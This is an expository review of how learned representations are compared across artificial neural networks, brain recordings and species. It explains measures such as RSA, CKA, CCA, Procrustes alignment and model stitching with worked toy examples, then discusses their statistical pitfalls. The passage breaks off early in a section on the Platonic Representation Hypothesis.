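# Embeddings as a shared format: comparing learned representations across neural networks, brains and species

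## What an embedding is, in a network and in a brain

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a system uses to encode an item. The term comes from machine learning, where an artificial neural network converts a word or a photograph into hundreds or thousands of numbers and uses them in its further computation. Brains contain something similar. When a monkey looks at a photograph, many of its neurons respond by different amounts, and a researcher can record those amounts as a vector. Both kinds of vector are points in a space with one dimension per number, and the same mathematics applies to both. Researchers can therefore compare how two networks, two people or two species arrange the same items. *Neural population geometry* (2021), a review covering neuroscience and machine learning, treats the geometry of these spaces as a level of description between the single neuron and behaviour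 that biological and artificial networks share.

### A small example

A very small language model might give each word only two numbers, such as (3, 4) for "cat", (4, 3) for "dog" and (−4, 3) for "truck". On a graph, cat and dog are 1.4 units apart, while truck is about 7 from cat and 8 from dog. Real models learn these values from data. Word2Vec, a widely used method from 2013, starts with random vectors and gradually adjusts them until each word's vector helps to predict the words around it. "Cat" and "dog" appear near many of the same words, such as "vet" and "fed", so their vectors end up close together. An image network can reach a similar result by learning to name the objects in many photographs.

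A single number in an embedding usually has no meaning that a person could name. Most of the information is in the distances and angles between vectors, and the pattern they form is called the system's representational geometry. A network also has many embeddings, because each layer produces its own vector, so comparing a network's embedding with something else involves choosing a layer. In current language models, the vector for "bank" also changes with the sentence around it.

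### The population response

In a brain, the counterpart of an embedding is the population response to a stimulus, which lists the activity of each of many recorded neurons. An experimenter might show a picture for a fifth of a second and count the spikes (brief electrical pulses) that each of 200 neurons fires, which gives 200 numbers.

Noda, Aschauer and colleagues (2024), in *Representational maps in the brain*, set out what such a space needs to count as a map. Different items must evoke distinct patterns, and the similarity of the patterns must reflect relations among the items in a way that neural computation can use. They contrast this with a code in which all the patterns are distinct but equally far apart. Such a code would tell items apart, but an animal could infer nothing from its response to an unfamiliar fruit. In a map, that response would fall near those to fruits the animal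 already knew.

The space has as many dimensions as there are neurons, but the responses fill far fewer, since many neurons rise and fall together and others hardly fire. *The geometry of cognition* (2026), a review of methods for finding these few dimensions, reports that different variables, such as a sensory signal and a movement, can occupy nearly perpendicular directions, which reduces the interference between them. Brain areas, like the layers of a network, have different maps. Early sensory areas arrange stimuli mostly by physical properties and later ones by category, so two pictures that are far apart in an early area may be close together in a later one.

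Researchers can measure a network much more completely than a brain. They can read every unit of a network for any number of inputs, and the same input gives the same vector each time, apart from rounding. Nobody can do this with a mammal's brain. The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons, and any recording captures only a sample of them. That sample has to be large and representative for the estimated map to resemble the real one.

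Responses also vary from one presentation to the next. If each of *n* neurons adds independent noise of variance σ² to its response, the squared distance between two measured responses exceeds the true squared distance by 2*n*σ² on average. Even two responses to the same picture will therefore differ. Averaging over *m* repeats of each picture reduces the excess to 2*n*σ²/*m*, which is why experimenters show each picture many times.

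### Electrodes and scanners

The instrument determines what each entry of the vector represents. An electrode is a fine wire or silicon probe that picks up the voltage pulses of nearby neurons. It can distinguish single cells and time individual spikes to about a millisecond. A single wire records one or a few neurons at a time, so an experimenter has to build up a population over many sessions. A modern probe such as Neuropixels has hundreds of recording sites and can record hundreds of neurons at once. Much of the noise comes from the neurons themselves. For many cortical cells, the variance of the spike count is about as large as its mean, so a cell that averages 25 spikes will often produce 20 or 30. Electrodes require surgery, so they are used only in animals and a small number of patients.

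Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) requires none, and most human data come from it. The scanner measures the change in blood oxygen that follows neural activity by some seconds, in small blocks of tissue called voxels. A voxel two or three millimetres across contains hundreds of thousands of neurons. One scan covers the whole brain in tens of thousands of voxels, but the signal typically changes by only a few per cent or less, and breathing, head movement and scanner drift add noise. Combining many neurons into one signal also loses information. A voxel with an even mixture of neurons that respond more strongly to faces and neurons that respond more strongly to houses may respond equally to both.

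Miller, Hale and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Principles for Next-Generation Neuroscience*, argue that electrode recordings are precise in time and space but reveal little about cell types and layers, and that imaging is too coarse in both time and space to study key cellular and population-level processes. Their criticism of imaging is probably too harsh for comparisons of geometry, because pooling signals across neurons can preserve the relations among stimuli wherever neurons with similar preferences sit close together. Still, a study that compares human brain scans with monkey electrode recordings is comparing two instruments as well as two species.

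In small animals, many laboratories instead use calcium imaging, in which a fluorescent protein brightens when a cell fires. It is slower than an electrode but records far more cells. One mouse dataset that Noda and colleagues discuss includes recordings from tens of thousands of neurons in six visual areas.

### Why the raw numbers do not compare

Subtracting one system's vector for "cat" from another's would give a meaningless result. Neuron 17 in one mouse is just the seventeenth cell that the experimenter's software found, and nothing makes it the counterpart of neuron 17 in another mouse. (Small nervous systems are a partial exception, since anatomists can find many of the same individual cells in different flies.) The vectors will often differ in length too, with 200 neurons from one animal and 350 from another.

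Two networks of identical design have vectors of the same length, but their units have no shared order. Training starts from random values, and nothing in it determines which unit ends up with which role. Swapping two units in a layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing connections, swaps two entries of the embedding but leaves the function the network computes unchanged. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 equivalent orderings. Separate training runs can also produce spaces that differ by something like a rotation, which mixes every coordinate with the others.

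The table below extends the toy model with a second training run, whose space is the first run's space rotated by 90 degrees, and with recordings from three neurons in an animal. All the numbers are invented.

| | First network | Second network | Animal (spikes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (3, 4) | (−4, 3) | (18, 31, 30) |
| dog | (4, 3) | (−3, 4) | (22, 30, 31) |
| truck | (−4, 3) | (−3, −4) | (6, 22, 15) |
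| distance cat–dog | 1.4 | 1.4 | 4.2 |
| distance cat–truck | 7.1 | 7.1 | 21.2 |
| distance dog–truck | 8.0 | 8.0 | 24.0 |

"Cat" has the same coordinates in the second network as "truck" has in the first, and neither network's coordinates resemble the animal's. But the distances between embeddings are identical in the two networks and three times as large in the animal, so their proportions are the same in all three.

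The psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman proposed this way of comparing in 1970, in *Second-Order Isomorphism of Internal Representations*, though they were studying minds rather than neurons. They expected the internal representation of a square to be more closely related to that of a rectangle than to that of a flash of green light, but saw no reason for it to be square. They had people judge how similar the shapes of fifteen US states were, once from the names and once from outlines, and the two sets of judgements agreed closely. The correspondence is "second-order" because it is between relations rather than between a thing and its representation.

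The method carries over directly. It compares the items with one another within each system, then compares the two resulting tables of relations. *The Topology and Geometry of Neural Representations* (2023) explains that using dissimilarities instead of response patterns allows direct comparison between individuals, species and computational models. Each step has many possible formulas, and the choice of formula affects the result.

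The method has limitations. In its basic form, it needs both systems to process the same items. A match may also be trivial. Two photographs of white dogs on grass have similar pixels, so any system that preserves even a crude part of its input will place them close together. Finally, a geometry does not by itself establish how the system uses it, and *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) warns that such measures cannot directly support causal claims.

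### Networks, individuals and species

Embeddings can be compared between networks, between individuals of one species and between species, and the answer to one comparison does not settle the others. With networks, the experimenter controls nearly everything and can test whether a match persists when the training data or the design changes. Individuals of a species share most of their genes and a plan of development, but not the details of their wiring or their experience. Noda and colleagues describe recordings of several hundred neurons in the piriform cortex of mice, a region that processes smell. In these recordings the relations among odours held from one mouse to the next, though experience could alter them. Comparisons between species depend on results of this kind, because a difference between a human and a macaque means little unless it exceeds the difference between two humans.

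When two species do match, they may have inherited the likeness from a common ancestor (homology) or evolved it separately (convergent evolution). Before Darwin's theory, the anatomist Richard Owen defined a homologue as "the same organ in different animals under every variety of form and function", a phrase quoted in *On the hodological criterion for homology*. Homologous organs therefore need not resemble each other. Puelles and Garcia-Calero (2026) insist on this point in *Field Homology in the Brain of Vertebrates*, and add that similar form or function can mislead where it has evolved separately. Miller and colleagues describe the centralised brains of vertebrates, insects and cephalopods (octopuses and their relatives) as a case of convergence. The six-layered neocortex, by contrast, occurs in every living mammal and in no other animals, which suggests a single early origin.

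How far inheritance can explain a match depends partly on how long ago the two lineages split. Biologists estimate this with a molecular clock. They count the differences between the genes of living species and use fossils to convert the count into years.

| Animal | Last common ancestor with humans, million years ago |
|---|---|
| Macaque | 25–29 |
| Mouse | about 80 |
| Ferret | about 80–92 |
| Zebrafish | about 430 |
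| Fruit fly | about 550–640, possibly more |

*Ancient evolutionary origins of epigenetic regulation associated with posttraumatic stress disorder* uses a date of about 25 million years ago for the split between humans and macaques, and *GC-biased gene conversion in X-chromosome palindromes* uses 29 million. The former also puts the split from rodents at 83 million years ago and the split from the group that includes dogs, and therefore ferrets, at 92 million, so humans are slightly more closely related to mice than to ferrets. The rodent and ferret dates may be a little too old. Álvarez-Carretero, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On the origin of animals and placental mammals*, favour an age of about 80 million years for the ancestor of all placental mammals, and neither split can be older than that ancestor. The macaque and mouse dates rest on unusually broad evidence. Kumar, Suleski and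 colleagues (2022), in *TimeTree 5*, a database of published divergence times, count 76 studies that date the split between humans and Old World monkeys and 65 that date the split between humans and mice, while most splits have one.

The zebrafish date is when ray-finned fishes split from the lineage that led to land vertebrates, which *Multi-locus phylogenetic analysis reveals the pattern and tempo of bony fish evolution* places at 427 million years ago. The fly date is uncertain. Carlisle, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Ediacaran origin and Ediacaran-Cambrian diversification of Metazoa*, date the ancestor that flies and humans share to between 574 and 553 million years ago. dos Reis, Thawornwattana and colleagues (2015), in *Uncertainty in the Timing of Origin of Animals*, had dated the ancestor of all two-sided animals, which lived at or shortly before the same split, to between 638 and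 596 million years ago, or as early as 759 million under another reading of the fossils. The disagreement matters little for comparing brains, since on any of these dates the fly is many times more distant from humans than the mouse is.

### What a match is evidence for

Suppose the hypothesis is that some task, or the structure of the world itself, pushes any capable system towards a particular geometry. A match between two systems supports this only to the extent that the match would be less likely without the push, as measured by the ratio P(match | push) / P(match | no push). Inheritance alone makes a match between humans and macaques likely, so the ratio stays close to 1; with made-up probabilities of 0.95 and 0.9, it is 1.06. Inheritance is a weaker explanation for a match between humans and flies, and made-up probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1 would give a ratio of 6. A failure to match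 is more informative between close relatives, because common descent should have produced agreement.

However, distantly related species may share a trait without having evolved it independently. In both flies and mice, the circuit that detects visual motion splits the signal from the light receptors into ON and OFF pathways, derives direction at a later stage and then combines the two into a signal for one of four directions. *Putting the "Biology" Back into "Neurobiology"* discusses the case under the heading of deep homology, and also takes it as a sign that the solution is robust. If the common ancestor already had the circuit, though, it evolved once and was retained, which suggests that it works well but not that other lineages would have evolved it too. *Neural architectures in the light of comparative connectomics* notes that such deep homologies between distant groups have been suggested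 on the basis of gene expression, development and neural organisation. Two species are too few to decide a case, and Miller and colleagues recommend plotting the trait on a family tree with many species. Work of that kind on sea slugs showed that what looked like a single behaviour had evolved several times, with different circuits producing it.

An animal and an artificial network have no common ancestor, so a match between them can't be homology, but it may still have a mundane cause. Engineers took some network designs from neuroscience, and *Brain-AI convergence* lists features that AI systems and the cortex share, including learning from prediction errors. The training data matters as much. Image networks learn from photographs that people took of things that interested them and often labeled, so agreement with the human visual cortex may partly reflect human choices in the data. This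 explanation is weaker when the network is compared with a mouse or a fly.

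## How the similarity of two spaces is measured

Checking that two systems keep the same distances, up to scale, is only one way to compare them. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) surveys more than thirty measures, which differ in what can change between two spaces without affecting the score. For some, this is little more than the order of the units. Others also allow rotation, and the most permissive allow any linear remixing of the units. All the measures below need matched items. Alignment without them is possible but harder.

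### Three toy systems

Suppose that three systems each use two units to encode a mouse, an elephant, a pin and a ship.

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| mouse | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| elephant | (0, 1) | (−2, 0) | (0, 4) |
| pin | (4, 0) | (0, 8) | (1, 0) |
| ship | (4, 1) | (−2, 8) | (1, 4) |

In system A, the first unit encodes whether an item is an animal, the second encodes its size, and animacy separates the items more than size does. System B is A rotated by 90 degrees and doubled in scale. System C has the same two features as A, but size separates the items more. In all three systems, the items are at the corners of a rectangle four times as long as it is wide, but C arranges them differently. The mouse's nearest neighbour is the elephant in A and B, and the pin in C.

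In the formulas, X is one system's responses, with a row for each item and a column for each unit, and Y is the other's. Most measures start by subtracting each column's mean. The columns of A then become (−2, −2, 2, 2) and (−½, ½, −½, ½), and those of C become (−½, −½, ½, ½) and (−2, 2, −2, 2). The norm ‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is √17 for both A and C. The transpose Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns exchanged.

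### Matching units one to one

The strictest approach pairs each unit in one system with a unit in the other. For each possible pairing, the researcher correlates the paired units across the items and averages the results, then keeps the pairing with the highest average:

score = max over pairings of (1/p) Σ corr(xⱼ, its partner in Y), where p is the number of units.

This ignores the order of the units and the scale and baseline of each one. A's first unit has responses (0, 0, 4, 4) and B's first unit has (0, −2, 0, −2), which gives a correlation of 0. The two second units also correlate at 0. Pairing A's first unit with B's second gives 1, but the remaining pair then gives −1, so the average is still 0. A and C score 1, even though one feature is shrunk and the other stretched in C, because correlation ignores scale.

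Unit matching makes sense when the identity of individual units matters, as with the recognisable neurons of a fly. Klabunde and colleagues also describe a "soft" version for systems with different numbers of units, in which one unit can be partly matched to several others.

### Rotating one space onto the other

Procrustes alignment looks for the rotation or reflection Q that brings X closest to Y, which means minimising ‖XQ − Y‖. The solution is direct. One computes the matrix XᵀY and its singular values, which measure how strongly the two systems vary together along matched directions. The smallest achievable squared distance is

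‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 × (sum of the singular values of XᵀY).

In this raw form, B's doubled size would count as a difference from A. Dividing the sum of singular values by ‖X‖‖Y‖ removes the effect of scale and gives a similarity between 0 and 1. For A and B, the singular values are 32 and 2, and ‖X‖‖Y‖ is √17 × √68 = 34, so the similarity is 34/34 = 1. For A and C, the singular values are 4 and 4, so the similarity is 8/17, or about 0.47. No rotation brings A closer to C than it already is.

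### Comparing tables of relations

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) turns Shepard and Chipman's second-order comparison into a score, by listing the dissimilarities of all pairs of items in each system and correlating the two lists. Four items make six pairs. With ordinary (Euclidean) distance, the lists are:

| Pair | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| mouse–elephant | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| mouse–pin | 4 | 8 | 1 |
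| mouse–ship | 4.12 | 8.25 | 4.12 |
| elephant–pin | 4.12 | 8.25 | 4.12 |
| elephant–ship | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| pin–ship | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Each number in B's list is exactly twice the matching number in A's, so their correlation is 1. The lists for A and C both have a mean of 3.04. The products of their paired deviations from that mean add up to −5.49, and the squared deviations in each list add up to 12.51. The Pearson correlation between A and C is therefore −5.49/12.51, or about −0.44.

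That is the result with Pearson's correlation, which *Geometry-aware similarity metrics for neural representations on Riemannian and statistical manifolds* (2026) uses in its definition of RSA. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) uses Spearman's correlation, which keeps only the rank order of the distances. On the same six pairs, Spearman's correlation between A and C is +0.50. The same two pairs are the farthest apart in both systems, and ranking gives this agreement more weight. Two laboratories could therefore report RSA scores for A and C with different signs. The score also depends on how dissimilarity is measured. As *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models* (2023) explains, Euclidean distance ignores a shift of the whole space, while cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) ignores a change of scale.

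Centred kernel alignment (CKA) also compares tables of relations, but it fills them with dot products of the centred vectors instead of distances. The linear version, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, made popular for comparing networks, has a short formula:

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

For A and C, YᵀX has 4 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the numerator is 16 + 16 = 32. XᵀX has 16 and 1 on its diagonal and YᵀY has 1 and 16, so each norm is √257. The score is 32/257, or about 0.12. For A and B, the score is 1028/1028 = 1.

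CKA cannot fall below 0, so it has no way to register the reversal that gives Pearson's RSA its negative value.

### Allowing any linear map

An encoding model allows much more freedom. It predicts every unit of Y as a weighted sum of the units of X, with the weights W that minimise ‖Y − XW‖². The score is the share of variance explained:

R² = 1 − ‖Y − XW‖² / ‖Y‖².

Multiplying A's first unit by ¼ and its second by 4 gives C exactly, so R² is 1. In practice, researchers fit the weights on some stimuli and test them on others. They usually add a penalty λ‖W‖² on large weights (ridge regression), which restricts the map. With λ = 1, A still predicts B with an R² of 0.98, but its R² for C drops to 0.76, because the map to C needs a large weight to magnify size. The score also depends on which space is used to predict the other, so a network may predict a brain area well even if the area predicts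 the network badly.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) treats the two systems alike. It finds the weighted sum of X's units and the weighted sum of Y's units that correlate most strongly with each other, then repeats the search among sums uncorrelated with those already found. The usual score is the mean squared correlation, (1/p) Σ ρᵢ². For A and C both correlations are 1, so the score is 1. A common variant, SVCCA, first keeps only the directions with the most variance, typically enough to explain 99 per cent of it. In A, animacy accounts for 16/17 of the variance, or 94 per cent. A 99 per cent threshold therefore keeps both features and the score stays at 1, but a 90 per cent threshold would keep only animacy in A and only size in C, and the score would be 0.

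One reasonable argument for ignoring invertible linear maps is that a network's next layer can undo them, so they don't change what the network can compute. Kornblith and colleagues object that these maps affect training, since gradient descent learns fastest along directions with large variance. They also found that separately trained networks tend to agree on which directions have large variance, and a measure like CCA discards that agreement.

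They tested the point by training ten networks of identical design from different random starting values. For each layer of one network, they asked which layer of another was most similar, and counted how often it was the corresponding layer. The layers matched 99.3 per cent of the time with CKA, 45.4 per cent with linear regression and between 1.4 and 10.6 per cent with CCA, depending on how they summarised the correlations. This is good evidence for CKA in that setting, though they didn't test the regressions on held-out images, so overfitting may explain part of the gap. With transformers, the design behind current language models, all the measures did much better than chance.

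### Comparing neighbours

A mutual nearest-neighbour score ignores everything except which items are close together. For each item *i*, one lists its *k* closest items in each space, counts how many appear on both lists, divides by *k* and averages over the *n* items:

score = (1/n) Σ |Nₓ(i) ∩ Nᵧ(i)| / k.

Klabunde and colleagues describe a variant that divides by the number of items that appear on either list instead. In A, mouse and elephant are each other's nearest neighbours, as are pin and ship. In C, the pairs are mouse and pin, and elephant and ship. The overlap at *k* = 1 is therefore 0. At *k* = 2 it is 1, because each item has the same two nearest neighbours in both spaces, only in a different order. This example is extreme because it has only four items, but *k* should always be reported, along with the score that unrelated spaces would get by chance, which is *k*/(*n* − 1).

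### Joining two networks

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's embedding. The experimenter freezes both networks, takes the front of network *f* up to some layer and the back of network *g* from some layer on, and puts a small trainable map T between them:

stitched(x) = g_back(T(f_front(x))).

The score is the accuracy of the stitched network relative to that of *g*. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) distinguishes two ways to find T. "Task loss matching" trains T to make the final answers correct, while "direct matching" fits it to reproduce the vectors that *g*'s own front would have produced. Both methods would work for A and C if T can be any linear map. If C's back end labels an item large when its second number exceeds 2, T only has to multiply A's second number by 4.

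*Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that typical networks trained by gradient descent can be stitched together with little change in accuracy. It also found that stitching in embeddings learned with more data, greater width or longer training could improve a weaker network. A similarity score such as CKA could not have shown this, because it doesn't measure which of two representations is better.

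A working stitch does not prove that the embeddings match, though. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, joined layers of small image networks and got high accuracy even when the sending layer came much later in its network than the receiving layer. They suspect that the map produced other vectors that happened to give the right answers. Direct matching guards against this, but it no longer tests the task itself. Stitching also requires access to the receiver's inner layers, which rules out most comparisons with brains.

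### What "similar" leaves out

| Measure | Differences it ignores | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit matching by correlation | order, scale and baseline of units | 0 | 1 |
| Normalised Procrustes | shift, overall scale, rotation, reflection | 1 | 0.47 |
| RSA (Euclidean, Pearson) | shift, overall scale, rotation, reflection | 1 | −0.44 |
| RSA (Euclidean, Spearman) | also any change that keeps the order of distances | 1 | 0.50 |
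| Linear CKA | shift, overall scale, rotation, reflection | 1 | 0.12 |
| Linear regression without penalty | any invertible linear map of the predictor | 1 | 1 |
| CCA | any invertible linear map of either system | 1 | 1 |
| Nearest neighbours, *k* = 1 | anything that keeps each item's closest neighbour | 1 | 0 |

Whether A is more like B or more like C depends on which differences we ignore. A and C are the same for a researcher who wants to know which features a system encodes, but for one who wants to know which items the system would confuse, A and B are the same and C is quite different. The choice of which differences to ignore determines which pairs of systems count as perfect matches, but it doesn't determine the scores of other pairs. Three of the measures in the table ignore the same differences and still give three different scores for A and C.

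### How the measures relate

These measures are more closely related than their formulas suggest. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, consider a downstream neuron that has to compute a target value for each item, such as 1 for animals and −1 for objects, as a weighted sum of the units. They find the best weights for each system under a penalty, then measure how well the two outputs agree. Averaged over all possible targets and normalised, this agreement equals linear CKA if the penalty is on the size of the weights, and the CCA score if it is on the size of the output.

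In the toy example, a neuron penalized for large weights reads animacy from A with strength 16 and from C with strength 1, and for size the strengths are reversed. The agreement is (16 × 1 + 1 × 16)/(16² + 1²) = 32/257, which is again the CKA score. Under CCA's penalty, all four strengths are 1 and the agreement is perfect. Choosing between CKA and CCA therefore requires an assumption about whether strong connections take more resources for the reader, as they may well do for a brain. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point that the differences a measure ignores define the set of readouts it permits.

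Some scores also constrain others. Harvey and colleagues prove that a small Procrustes distance guarantees a small average difference between decoders, while the reverse holds only when the responses have few effective dimensions. They measure the number of effective dimensions by the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ are the variances along the principal directions. (System A has a participation ratio of 17²/257, or 1.1, because animacy accounts for nearly all its variance.) *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that if linear CKA is close to 1, Procrustes similarity and ridge regression scores must also be high, but that a good regression score does not guarantee a high CKA. Systems A and C are a small example of the latter. The two sets of results are compatible because CKA and normalised Procrustes give perfect scores to the same pairs of systems but can differ when the match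 is imperfect.

RSA and CKA are closely related. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) writes CKA as CCA with each direction weighted by its variance, and notes that RSA differs from CKA mainly in using distances instead of dot products. On real data they often agree. In a brain-imaging study of people looking at scenes, *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025), the CKA and RSA scores of brain regions correlated at 0.91. The differences were systematic, though. CKA gave higher scores to a region of high-level visual cortex and lower ones to early visual areas, because it gives more weight to the few directions with the most variance.

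Benchmarks for these measures need cases where the right answer is known, such as the layer-matching test. *ReSi* (2024) extends the idea to a common benchmark for measures from several families, including CCA, alignment and similarity tables. Benchmarks can also check measures against the networks' behaviour. Klabunde and colleagues point out that if two networks give different outputs, their embeddings must differ at some layer, unless the difference arises only in the final classification step. But two networks can also give the same outputs with different embeddings, so a benchmark can catch a measure that misses real differences more easily than one that exaggerates them.

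### Noise, chance and too few stimuli

The noise ceiling is the score, below 1, that a perfect model would get against noisy recordings. One way to estimate it is to split the repeats of each stimulus into two halves and correlate the dissimilarity matrices of the halves. If the correlation is 0.6, the reliability of the full data is 2 × 0.6/(1 + 0.6) = 0.75, and a perfect model would correlate with the data at about √0.75 = 0.87. A model that scores 0.52 has reached 60 per cent of that ceiling.

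When a study has several people or animals, researchers often estimate the ceiling by predicting each one's responses from those of the others. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (Avitan and Golan, 2025) uses an experiment in which 30 people looked at the same 1,000 sets of three pictures and chose the odd one out in each. The majority choice of the other 29 people matched a person's own choice 67.8 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. Such a ceiling counts real differences between people as noise, so a model tailored to one person could exceed it.

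Researchers use a permutation test to check whether a similarity score could have arisen by chance. *Examining Similarity Structure* (Shinkareva, Wang and Wedell, 2013) describes the procedure, which is to shuffle the stimulus labels of one dissimilarity matrix, moving each row together with its column, then recompute the correlation, and repeat this many times. The p-value is the proportion of shuffles that give a correlation at least as high as the real labels do. Shuffling the distances individually would be wrong because they are not independent. For example, in a space with four items, moving one item changes three of the six distances.

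The toy example has too few stimuli to give a significant result. Its four stimuli can be labelled in 24 ways, and 4 of these leave the distances of a rectangle unchanged, so even the perfect match between A and B has a p-value of 4/24, or 0.17. Adding a few more stimuli solves this, since eight can be ordered in 40,320 ways. A significant result still indicates only that the two geometries have some relation. It does not show whether the score would hold for other stimuli or other people, so *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2021) resamples both.

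A linear map can also fit too easily when there are few stimuli and many units. After centring, a linear map from three independent units can reproduce any arrangement of four items. If system A had a third unit that fired at random, a regression without a penalty could fit A perfectly to any set of responses to the four items. Kornblith and colleagues prove more generally that when there are at least as many units as stimuli, a measure unaffected by invertible linear maps gives the same score to every full-rank set of responses. Testing on held-out stimuli shows that such a fit does not generalise, but it does not improve the map.

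That theorem does not apply to CKA, but CKA can be biased towards high scores for unrelated systems. In a high-dimensional space, random vectors are nearly perpendicular and have nearly equal lengths. Two systems of pure noise therefore produce similar tables of dot products, with large values on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere. With *p* units in each system and *n* stimuli, their expected CKA is roughly *p*/(*p* + *n*), or 0.91 for 1,000 units and 100 stimuli. Klabunde and colleagues stress the need for a debiased estimator in such cases, and *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) examines the problem. Scores can also rise with network size, which requires a separate calibration.

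### Features that go together

Suppose the experimenter replaces the elephant with a shrew and the pin with a ferry, so that every animal is small and every object is large. If the shrew has the mouse's coordinates and the ferry has the ship's, then in both A and C, two items of the same kind are 0 apart, and an animal and an object are 4.12 apart. RSA and CKA both rise to 1, although one system still relies mostly on animacy and the other on size.

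Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, argue that this could happen in real comparisons between networks and brains. They trained an image network on photographs in ten categories, adding to each photograph a single pixel whose position depended on its category. They placed the pixels far apart for categories that were far apart in a normally trained network. The new network learned to rely entirely on the pixel, classifying images with it perfectly and images without it at close to chance. Yet on images with the pixel, its RSA score with the normal network was about as high as the score between two normal networks. The score was much lower when the pixel positions did not follow the normal network's geometry.

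They then did the same with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex (IT) of macaques, the late stage of the visual pathway that responds to whole objects. A network that relied on a small white patch matched the monkeys' geometry as well as a network trained on ordinary photographs did. For human IT, they positioned the patches by category without using the brain data, putting those for animate categories near one another and those for faces nearer still. The score again equalled that of a normally trained network.

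A weakness of the brain comparisons is that the monkeys and people had seen the pictures without any patches or pixels, and the networks' scores were low when they received those same pictures. In a real experiment, a confound would have to be in the pictures that both systems saw. Still, the human result is worrying, because photographs of related categories tend to resemble each other in colour, texture and shape together, and any one of these could produce the hierarchy of animals, faces and objects that many studies report. Dujmović and colleagues claim only that a high score cannot rule out such confounds, not that they have shown confounds explain published scores.

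The natural reply is to choose stimuli in which the features vary independently. The original four items do this because they include a large animal and a small object, and with them the RSA score of A and C falls from 1 to −0.44. Dujmović and colleagues recommend such experiments and also "controversial stimuli", which researchers design so that competing models make different predictions. A later paper, *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic*, also recommends manipulating images. This works for any confound that someone has thought of, but natural photographs contain far too many features to separate them all. A match on controlled stimuli therefore rules out particular alternatives and leaves others open.

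Scores can also be misleadingly low for networks that perform the same computation. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes networks that each computed, for two sets of inputs, whether a sum was odd or even. Under RSA, two such networks were less similar to each other than either was to a network that computed only simple features. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) shows that symmetries in the stimuli can allow many codes that work equally well but have different geometries. Noise from continued training can even make a network drift from one of these codes to another, changing its similarity matrix but not its function.

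### When flexible fitting picks the wrong model

Many studies fit a linear map from each of several networks to brain data or human judgements, and conclude that the network with the best predictions is the most human-like. Avitan and Golan tested whether this procedure can find the right answer when one exists. They used 20 image networks and 4.5 million human odd-one-out choices among 1,854 object photographs. For each network, they multiplied the image vectors, X, by a full matrix of weights, W, fitted so that dot products between the resulting vectors predicted which two pictures people would group together. They then adjusted the randomness of each model's choices to match that of people.

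Next they used one fitted network in place of the human population to generate artificial choices. They then fitted new weights to these choices for all 20 networks, including the generator, starting from each network's original embeddings. The procedure succeeded if the generator predicted held-out choices best. Guessing would identify it 5 per cent of the time.

With a few thousand choices, the success rate stayed below 20 per cent, and with 100,000, a more typical size for an experiment, it stayed below 50 per cent. Even with 4.2 million it did not reach 80 per cent. Giving every network the same number of adjustable weights did not help. The errors were also systematic, as a version of OpenAI's CLIP was repeatedly the best match for data that other networks had generated. Networks whose geometry had to change most to fit the human data were the hardest to recover. Their fitted versions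 were so different from the original embeddings that another network could often be adjusted to the same geometry more easily.

Less flexible fits identified the source more reliably but predicted human choices less well. Neither extreme is satisfactory, since a network could share most of its structure with people and still need some reweighting. The study used only behaviour, and Avitan and Golan caution that the problem may be more or less severe with neural recordings, which provide many continuous values per stimulus instead of one choice. They note that RSA without fitting has distinguished cortical areas in realistic simulations. Real experiments are harder in one respect, because the true model is not among the candidates.

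Avitan and Golan suggest running such recovery tests before trusting a ranking, and choosing stimuli on which the candidate models disagree. They also suggest restricting the map, for example to the class of transforms that turn one animal's responses into another's.

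## Whether AI models are converging on one representation

Image networks that start from different random values often end up with similar embeddings, as the layer-matching and stitching experiments found. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) went much further in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They argued that neural networks with different training data and objectives are converging on one shared statistical model of reality, even when some are trained only on images and others only on text. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know the world only from shadows on a wall. In the hypothesis, pictures and sentences are the shadows, and a capable enough network recovers the structure of the world that produced them.

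Parts of the idea were older. In 2015, Lenc and Vedaldi stitched together image networks trained on different collections of photographs, and the result still worked well. Bansal and colleagues later described an "Anna Karenina scenario", in which all successful networks represent the world in the same way. Huh and colleagues extended this to different kinds of data and proposed what the networks were converging on. That proposal matters because networks could develop similar representations just by learning the same quirks of the same dataset.

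### The original measurements

Their first experiment compared 78 image networks on 1,000 photographs of places, using the mutual nearest-neighbour score with *k* = 10. Networks that solved more of 19 classification tasks had embeddings more similar to one another, while the weak networks' embeddings varied. However, 49 of the 78 were small networks of one design, and most of these had learned from different collections of realistic or synthetic images. The weak networks' embeddings may therefore have varied because of differences in their training images.

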